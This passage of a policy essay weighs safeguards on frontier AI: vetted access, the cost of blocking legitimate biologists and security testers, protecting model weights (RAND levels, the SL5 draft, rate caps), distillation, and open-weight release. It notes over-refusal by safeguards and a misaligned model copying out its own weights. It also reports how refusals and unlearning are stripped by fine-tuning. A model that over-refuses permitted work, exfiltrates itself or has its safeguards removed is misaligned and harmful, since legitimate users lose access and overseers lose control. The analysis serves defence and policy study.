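The proposal keeps a content filter as its middle tier but gives filters a smaller role. Its argument applies best to specialized tools that produce sequences. A classifier has more information to use when a chatbot explains a laboratory method in English, and Anthropic's August update suggests that classifiers can at least learn to distinguish a patient's question from a virologist's.

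Institutional vouching would help against a lone impostor, but not if the institution approved of the harmful work. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and a laboratory in such a program would presumably vouch for its staff. The provider would have to vet the institution too, and perhaps the government behind it.

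Current programs already rely on institutions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organizations using the company's specialized biology model to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight that prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. For researchers who need less, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organizations the company's general models for biological work, after they describe themselves and their intended uses. Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government.

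### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing their scores gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. The loss is modest for an ordinary user. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research, the gap between the 5.2 versions was under one point.

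An average, however, doesn't show which users the safeguards affect most. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. That figure would be the same if the other 5% were all sessions by biologists and security testers, and the model switched every time they used it. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers who learned that the model would reroute questions in these fields. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

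Refusing a defender can also leave other people exposed, because a flaw that an excluded maintainer would have found stays unfixed for everyone who uses the software. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organizations had been offered Mythos Preview at the time.

The companies' main reply is that the blocks are temporary and shrinking, and the record partly supports them. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session than the previous ones did, and the August biology update came two months after launch. But the most valuable professional uses remain blocked, and for those the companies now offer vetting instead of better filters.

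### Whether vetting can bear the weight

A passport check proves an applicant's identity but not their intent, and the applicant writes the accompanying description of the work. At the higher tiers, a small penetration testing firm must also show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent client reference or report. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements address the problem of spies who pose as security testers, as in the 2025 espionage case.

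Yet the applicant still supplies the confirmation, along with the statements about many of the required security controls. A patient intelligence agency could register a company, hire certified staff and wait a year. The best argument for vetting is that it helps even when it can't establish an applicant's intentions. It makes a false identity more expensive, gives investigators a name and an address, and lets the company withdraw access from everyone in an organization at once. This will discourage most criminals, but a state may treat the expense as routine.

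Stolen credentials are an easier problem to address. The activist described earlier used stolen API keys for a month. Defense Access now accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, it will accept no keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organization controls. A thief could still take over an approved user's computer during a session, and more powerful accounts are more attractive to steal.

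Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic considers an applicant's line of work, the laws where it operates, the risk that a government could compel access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

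Money and nationality also affect who gets access. O'Shei objects that vetted access serves firms that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but not the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those firms' products depend on. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organizations, although a French hospital may run the same software as an American one.

Both companies have answered part of this criticism. Anthropic now lets open-source maintainers apply as individuals, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Published criteria are also an improvement on April's invitations. Somebody has to decide who gets access, and a developer knows its model better than a regulator would. But the developer is judging its own customers, and sometimes its competitors, and no outside body hears appeals. The government's role in Specialized Access gives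 the top tier some public authority, but it also makes foreign defenders' access depend on US policy.

Even a perfect vetting system would lose value as other developers caught up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Restricted release therefore gives defenders only a head start. The first 50 or so partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and fixing them is now the slow part. Finding flaws faster will not help much if people don't install the fixes, as happened before WannaCry.

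## Model weights as intellectual property and as hazardous material

Trusted access works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, because a stolen copy runs without accounts, identity checks or classifiers. The developer has reason to guard the weights both because it paid for them and earns money from them and because a thief could use them to hurt other people.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report whose security levels other researchers have since adopted, makes this distinction. It notes that AI companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that possible risks to national security also give the wider public a stake in protecting them.

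### Two views of one file

| Question | Weights as property | Weights as a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | The owner | Anyone whom a user of the stolen model harms |
| How much loss is tolerable? | Any loss that would cost more to prevent | Very little, if one theft could contribute to many deaths |
| How long does protection matter? | Until the model stops earning money | Until others have the capability anyway, or its targets have other defenses |
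| What can anyone do after a theft? | Sue for damages | Warn and defend the likely targets |
| Is it ever right to destroy the weights? | Almost never | Sometimes, to keep them from a thief |

A shop owner who loses 1% of stock to thieves may sensibly decide not to hire a guard, because the guard would cost more than the stolen stock. The owner of an explosives store shouldn't reason that way, because the neighbors could bear most of the loss.

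A court can order a rival company to stop using a stolen design and pay damages, but it can do little about weights held by a foreign intelligence service or posted anonymously online. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that the lost intellectual property is the smaller part of the harm. Thieves can remove the model's safety training, and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

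The two views can also lead to different decisions about when to stop protecting a model. A company may lose interest in an old model once customers have moved to its successor, although a thief could still do harm with it. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws, much as EternalBlue stopped working on computers with Microsoft's update. There is no equally quick remedy for a model that helps with pathogens. If the developer publishes the weights, guarding its own copy no longer keeps them from anyone.

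### Why an owner buys too little protection

Suppose a security measure costs $150 million and cuts the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the owner $2 billion and other people $20 billion. (These figures are invented.)

| | Owner's losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a theft happens | $2 billion | $22 billion |
| Value of cutting the chance by 5 points | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
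| Cost of the measure | $150 million | $150 million |
| Net result | −$50 million | +$950 million |

The owner declines, because it would be paying $150 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Society would gain $1.1 billion from the same measure, or $950 million after paying for it. A measure is worth buying when:

cut in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > cost

The owner and the public can agree on the cost and the chance and still disagree about the purchase, because they count different losses.

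The $20 billion is the least certain of these numbers, since nobody can forecast well what thieves would do with a model. But the measure is worth its cost as long as a theft would cost other people more than $1 billion. Part of the owner's $2 billion loss may not be a loss to society if the thief takes the owner's customers and serves them just as well. Even without the $2 billion, the measure is still worth $1 billion.

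A government could close the gap by paying a little over $50 million toward the measure. It could also make the owner liable for other people's losses. Liability for 5% of them, or $1 billion, would raise the owner's expected saving to $150 million, enough to break even. But victims would have to prove that the harm came from the stolen model, and a very large disaster could bankrupt the company before it had paid them all.

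*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in measures that companies "cannot justify commercially." The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority and partnerships between government and AI companies as the sixth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. The case for public money doesn't depend on their judgment, because it holds whenever outsiders would bear most of the loss. Thiergart has suggested cheaper rewards for companies that reach a high security level, such as access to low-cost power or exemptions from building rules.

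The gap in incentives also weakens frameworks that let each organization set its own targets, as the CSF does. RAND considers this freedom reasonable when an organization is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem when its security affects society broadly. The company in the example could write an honest profile, achieve every outcome in it, and still leave out a measure worth seven times its cost.

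### How far weights resemble a hazardous material

Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so a stock check cannot reveal the theft. Radioactive material decays and many chemicals degrade in storage, but a copied file works just as well after ten years. Border guards can find some radioactive material with detectors, but a drive that holds weights looks like any other drive.

Model weights are safer than most hazardous materials in that stored weights harm no one until somebody runs them. A storage tank, by contrast, can leak and injure people without anyone touching it.

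Running a model requires expensive computers but costs far less than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The cost of computing would therefore hardly stop a well-funded criminal group, let alone a state. It might stop a lone novice, who would need specialized chips and the skill to set them up.

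The size of the weight file helps defenders most. In 2024, RAND expected the weights of frontier models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. An engineer can memorize the outline of a model's design, but the weights have to leave over a network or on a device, and a company can monitor both routes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants, and a military takeover of the building. The researchers found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

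They then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and experts scored how feasible each method was for each class. Roughly, a defense against a method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could use it. Eight of the methods were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never prepare for them.

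| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
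| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

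RAND limited its study to the theft of weights, so even SL5 is not meant to stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets specific requirements for SL5, the highest security level. Version 0.1, a draft, came out in March 2026. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft mainly covers what a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

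The draft builds on NIST's main catalog of security controls and aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the company's critical assets. Even the most demanding standard for weights therefore uses traditional security terms.

Under the standard, a company would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves," each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed software may run. Two authorized people would always have to be present in the secure areas. Hardware would cap how much data could leave an enclave per second, so that a thief who defeated every other defense would still need too long to get the weights out:

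time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ maximum rate

If outbound traffic is capped at 10 kilobytes per second, stealing a two-terabyte file of model weights would take more than six years. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need about a year and seven months. The cap allows roughly 1,700 words of text per second, which is plenty for a small research group.

The cap is much weaker for a public service. If ten million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, the service sends out about 60 gigabytes daily, and a cap that allows this would also allow a thief to extract the two-terabyte file in about a month. RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate use. Given this arithmetic, both sides could be right about different kinds of use.

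Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company's models would increasingly be valuable for their use inside the company rather than for sales to customers. A company could not run today's public chat services on a network without outside connections, so it would have to offer customers a different model or accept weaker protection for the one it sells.

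They also acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. The standard classifies a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but this first version has no measures specifically against it.

### Secure hardware and deliberate destruction

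Weights are most exposed while a model is running, because ordinary chips need them in readable form. Confidential computing reduces that exposure. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the chip first proves its identity and that it is running approved software. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip blocks the rest of the computer from accessing its memory before it decrypts them. It encrypts the results before the computer regains access.

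Current chips don't fully manage this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would reveal. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth.

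The SL5 standard suggests that a secure chip may erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. Under RAND's SL5, a company should have no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a recovery system would give thieves another way in. RAND's SL1, where the danger is lower, includes backup and recovery tools.

Erasing one chip does little harm if another secure building has a copy, but destroying every copy is a much harder decision. In the invented example, suppose retraining the model would cost $500 million and thieves are about to break in. If the owner counts only its own $2 billion loss, it should destroy the weights when the chance of theft exceeds 25%. If it counts everyone's losses, which total $22 billion, it should destroy them when the chance exceeds about 2.3%. The owner has to act before the theft, because erasing the original afterward leaves the thief with the only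 copy.

### What developers promise and what has leaked

According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which roughly matches SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to make the company highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that design a new attack for one target. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against state theft, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because Anthropic had indicated only vaguely what resources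 it would spend. That grade predates Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether companies meet these levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures and others were much less secure. This was one informed person's impression, and companies may have improved since.

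Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in 2026. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Thieves have taken things other than model weights from AI companies. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly used Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model through a system meant for the company's outside vendors (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to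 its advanced Mythos AI model*). That was unauthorized use; a theft of the weights would be more serious, because Anthropic can close a vendor's account but could not switch off a stolen copy.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it secretly. RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

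### Ideas leak more easily than weights

The methods that make a model good can be worth as much as the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's levels to these methods and list 44 ways to obtain them. The weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but the methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. An employee can accidentally reveal one at a conference. A cap on outgoing data would not help, because the important part of a method may be only a few lines long.

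The main defense is compartmentalization, which means few people know the whole method. This hinders research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for methods than for weights at the top two levels, which may again require government help.

A stolen method is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model with it. But better methods make training cheaper for everyone who has them. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that cost $200 million in computing to train would cost about $25 million two years later. Some groups that could never steal the weights might eventually afford to train their own.

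### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights or learning its methods. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies legitimately distill their own large models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when someone distills another company's model against that company's terms, often through false accounts.

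In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies had exchanged messages with Claude 16 million times through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini (Lawfare). Anthropic's later count for operators linked to Alibaba alone was more than nine times as high. As early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

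On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (MeriTalk). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' development strategy (CyberScoop). China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander" (PC Gamer). The accusers are a rival government and the Chinese companies' competitors, so they have an interest in making the claim. But several companies have reported the same practice, and the agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

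Measures against the theft of weights do almost nothing here. At 1,000 words each, the 16 million answers would total about 100 gigabytes, a twentieth of the two-terabyte file, and the service would send out every one in normal use. A developer has to look for suspicious accounts instead, or reveal less in each answer, for example by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning.

Every one of these exchanges may be a loss to the owner, even if all the questions are about spreadsheets. The harm to the public depends on what the new model learned. If classifiers blocked the answers about pathogens, the copied answers contain little about them, and the result may be mostly a cheaper assistant. Cyber skills are harder to withhold because finding a software flaw is so similar to ordinary programming. The copying company also decides which safeguards the new model gets.

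Distilled models may also be less impressive than they look. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April memo, argued that their abilities may not hold up over time because developers are getting better at detecting and blocking distillation. A company that relied on a competitor's answers would have trouble improving its model if the answers stopped.

### Whether secrecy buys only months

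Protecting model weights may seem pointless if other developers will soon publish equally capable models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the US. If anyone can download an equal model in six months, stealing one today brings the danger forward by only six months.

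The objection is correct that a short lead reduces the harm a theft can do, and the incentive calculation can account for this. Suppose the $20 billion of harm to others assumes a 12-month lead and shrinks in proportion to the lead. If the owner's loss stays the same, the $150 million measure is worth buying until the lead falls below about 18 days. A six-month lead is well above that. If the estimated harm were smaller, the measure could stop being worth buying, and that would be the right result for an old model that many others already match.

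The value of a few months' delay also depends on how people use the time. The first Mythos release showed that a short delay can help software companies a lot if they fix the flaws they find. The same delay helps less in biology, because vaccines and stronger public health systems usually take longer.

How quickly competitors catch up can also change. If distillation is central to some competitors' strategy, a developer that blocked it would lengthen its lead.

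Thiergart gives a different reason to keep spending on security when rivals are close. Two countries with similar AI capabilities have more to gain from sabotaging each other's models, particularly if AI is speeding up AI research and a lost month is hard to recover. Security against sabotage protects the integrity of a company's model rather than its secrecy, so it remains just as useful after a rival releases an open-weight model.

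Secure buildings and chips also outlast the models they protect. Even if each model stayed ahead for only six months, a facility that protected ten models in succession during those periods would provide five years of protection.

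## Open-weight release and removing capabilities before release

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer restrict access to them. It gives up the user accounts, monitoring and classifiers that come with running the model itself, and it cannot recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights private can still release them later.

A license can forbid harmful uses, though enforcing it is hard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the license. Flaws in an open-weight model are also hard to repair, because a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, whereas a company can fix a model it hosts for everyone at once.

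A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are released, but they are easy to remove by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

Most people don't know how to fine-tune a model. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. If that costs the team $100 and 1,000 people download the altered copy, it works out to ten cents a person. A safeguard in an open model therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it and share the result.

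### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a standard ranking of protections called the hierarchy of controls. An employer should first try to eliminate a hazard, then replace it with something milder, then put an engineered barrier around it, then change how people work, and rely on protective equipment only as a last resort. Measures near the top depend less on people behaving correctly. For example, workers don't need to remember to wear masks against a toxic solvent if the workshop has stopped using it.

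*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling AI capabilities, distinguishes controls on the training data, the learning process and the finished system. The workplace ranking of controls also covers the people around the system, so it is a better guide to which controls still work after a model's weights are released.

| Level | Toxic solvent | Dangerous capability | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
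| Eliminate | Stop using it | Keep the relevant material out of training | Lasts until someone trains the capability back in |
| Substitute | Use a milder one | Release a weaker model | Lasts, though others can improve the model |
| Engineer | Fume hood | Classifiers, trained refusals, unlearning | Users can remove these |
| Administer | Permits and training | Vetting, terms of use, account monitoring | The developer loses nearly all of these |
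| Equip | Masks and gloves | Software fixes, vaccines and other defenses for likely targets | Still works |

Refusals count as engineered barriers because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, just as a saw with a guard still has its blade. Removing a capability ranks higher than guarding it because removal eliminates the hazard itself.

Removing a capability from a model may be less permanent than removing a solvent from a building, because anyone with the weights and the right text can try to teach the model what its developer left out. Removal deserves its high rank only to the extent that it lasts, and researchers have now tested several times whether it does.

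### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Software checked each document for words on a blocklist, and about 92% passed this check. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a classifier restored some of them at a late stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

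The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on one test of threat-related biology. The researchers then attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

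Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the text they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text would probably be harder to collect than their fairly harmless text.

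Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did block this, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They add that people who can find the documents could read them without a model. That is a fair point about experts, but a weaker one about novices who can find a paper and not understand it.

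The tests measured factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the researchers used harder subsets. A model that fails such a test may still be able to work out something useful by reasoning, particularly if it is much larger than the models tested.

Discarding whole documents also wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for their budget have too little dangerous skill to measure. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering,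 the fraction was about 1/30. The effect of both methods grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models.

### Viral data in biological models

Developers of specialized biological models usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard is filtering the training data. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, had a large set of viral proteins removed from its training data.

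Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein's function. The largest models did this better than the smallest, but for viral proteins the improvement was only 36% as large in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. For other proteins it was 99% as large, so filtering mainly limited the models' predictions for viral proteins.

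It was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance in 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The attackers needed no secret data, since most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost rose with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

Models trained on some families of viruses learned little about the families the researchers had withheld, so restricting data on the most dangerous families might work better than restricting the models. None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet knows how to estimate that ability from them.

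The loss to science is easier to see, because a vaccine designer wants to know how mutations change a viral protein, and a filtered model is worst at answering that question. The model can also get worse at related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared four ways to make a model worse at medicine. All four also made it worse at biology questions but affected other subjects much less.

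### Unlearning, suppression and removable modules

Developers have to filter training data before a model exists, whereas unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, which costs far less than training it again. So far, unlearning has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers train models to resist tampering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. They also tried teaching a model false biology, but this didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false material often raised the filtered models' scores.

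Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. At every fiftieth step of training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring a model with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
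| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering documents alone did, and the factor was only 3 for their smallest model. Yet 2.09 million tokens is about a hundredth of 1% of what the model read in training. On medical exam questions, suppression had also lost its lead over token filtering by the end of a longer attack. (These counts are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models, texts and tests of recovery.)

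A developer might keep the dangerous knowledge but store it separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained it to store what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code in a separate module for each. Deleting a module left a model much like one that had never seen the subject, and the deletion withstood the researchers' attacks about as well as filtering did. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and let vetted scientists use the complete model on its own servers.

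The method worked in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models. As with filtering, larger models fall further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the removed subject, but they still contain more knowledge of that subject than small models do.

All these methods suit knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents. They suit cyber skills less well, because a developer could delete every text about hacking and still have a model that can analyze code closely and find mistakes in it.

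### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

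The version fine-tuned for biology beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and scored lower on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with browsing. The version fine-tuned for hacking also scored below o3 and could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI rated o3 below its High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High either.

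This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, since an attacker would modify the model. It still gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more capable model.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as a comparable model trained without the cut, apparently because the remaining data was enough to learn from.

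METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not disclose its internal thresholds for High biological capability, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to them.

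The cyber results are less reassuring than they look, because the model failed mostly by managing its time badly, struggling with its tools or stopping too early. After a year of general progress, newer models do better on all three. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How far open models lag

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best public closed models.

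Companies often release new open-weight models. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

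A 20-point gap cannot be converted precisely into months, and a model can be close behind in coding but much further behind in virology. Still, a lag of under a year limits the head start that restricted access gives defenders.

### The case for open release, and the replies

Releasing weights openly helps defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, search its software for flaws and keep patients' data in the building without applying to an American company for access. But attackers get the same model on the same day. They can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a fix helps only after people install it. Which side gains more probably depends on the field, since software fixes arrive much sooner than vaccines.

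Releasing weights also helps research. Some work on how models represent knowledge internally requires the weights, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims much more thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for this reason, although Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs to avoid helping anyone misuse them. Developers could instead give vetted researchers private access, but they would then be deciding who gets to check their claims.

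Open-weight release can also counter the concentration of power over AI. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can adapt a published one to their own languages and institutions. This is a strong argument for publishing capable models but a much weaker one for publishing every capability. A ministry that wants a tutor in a neglected language loses little if the model lacks virology knowledge, so good filtering would preserve most of this benefit.

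Supporters also argue that the marginal risk of any one release is low when similar models are already public. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. But small increases compound, so Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

### Whether restriction could reduce safety

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can make people less safe if they have no supervised alternative, because demand would move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that nobody monitors. Gomes's examples include a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

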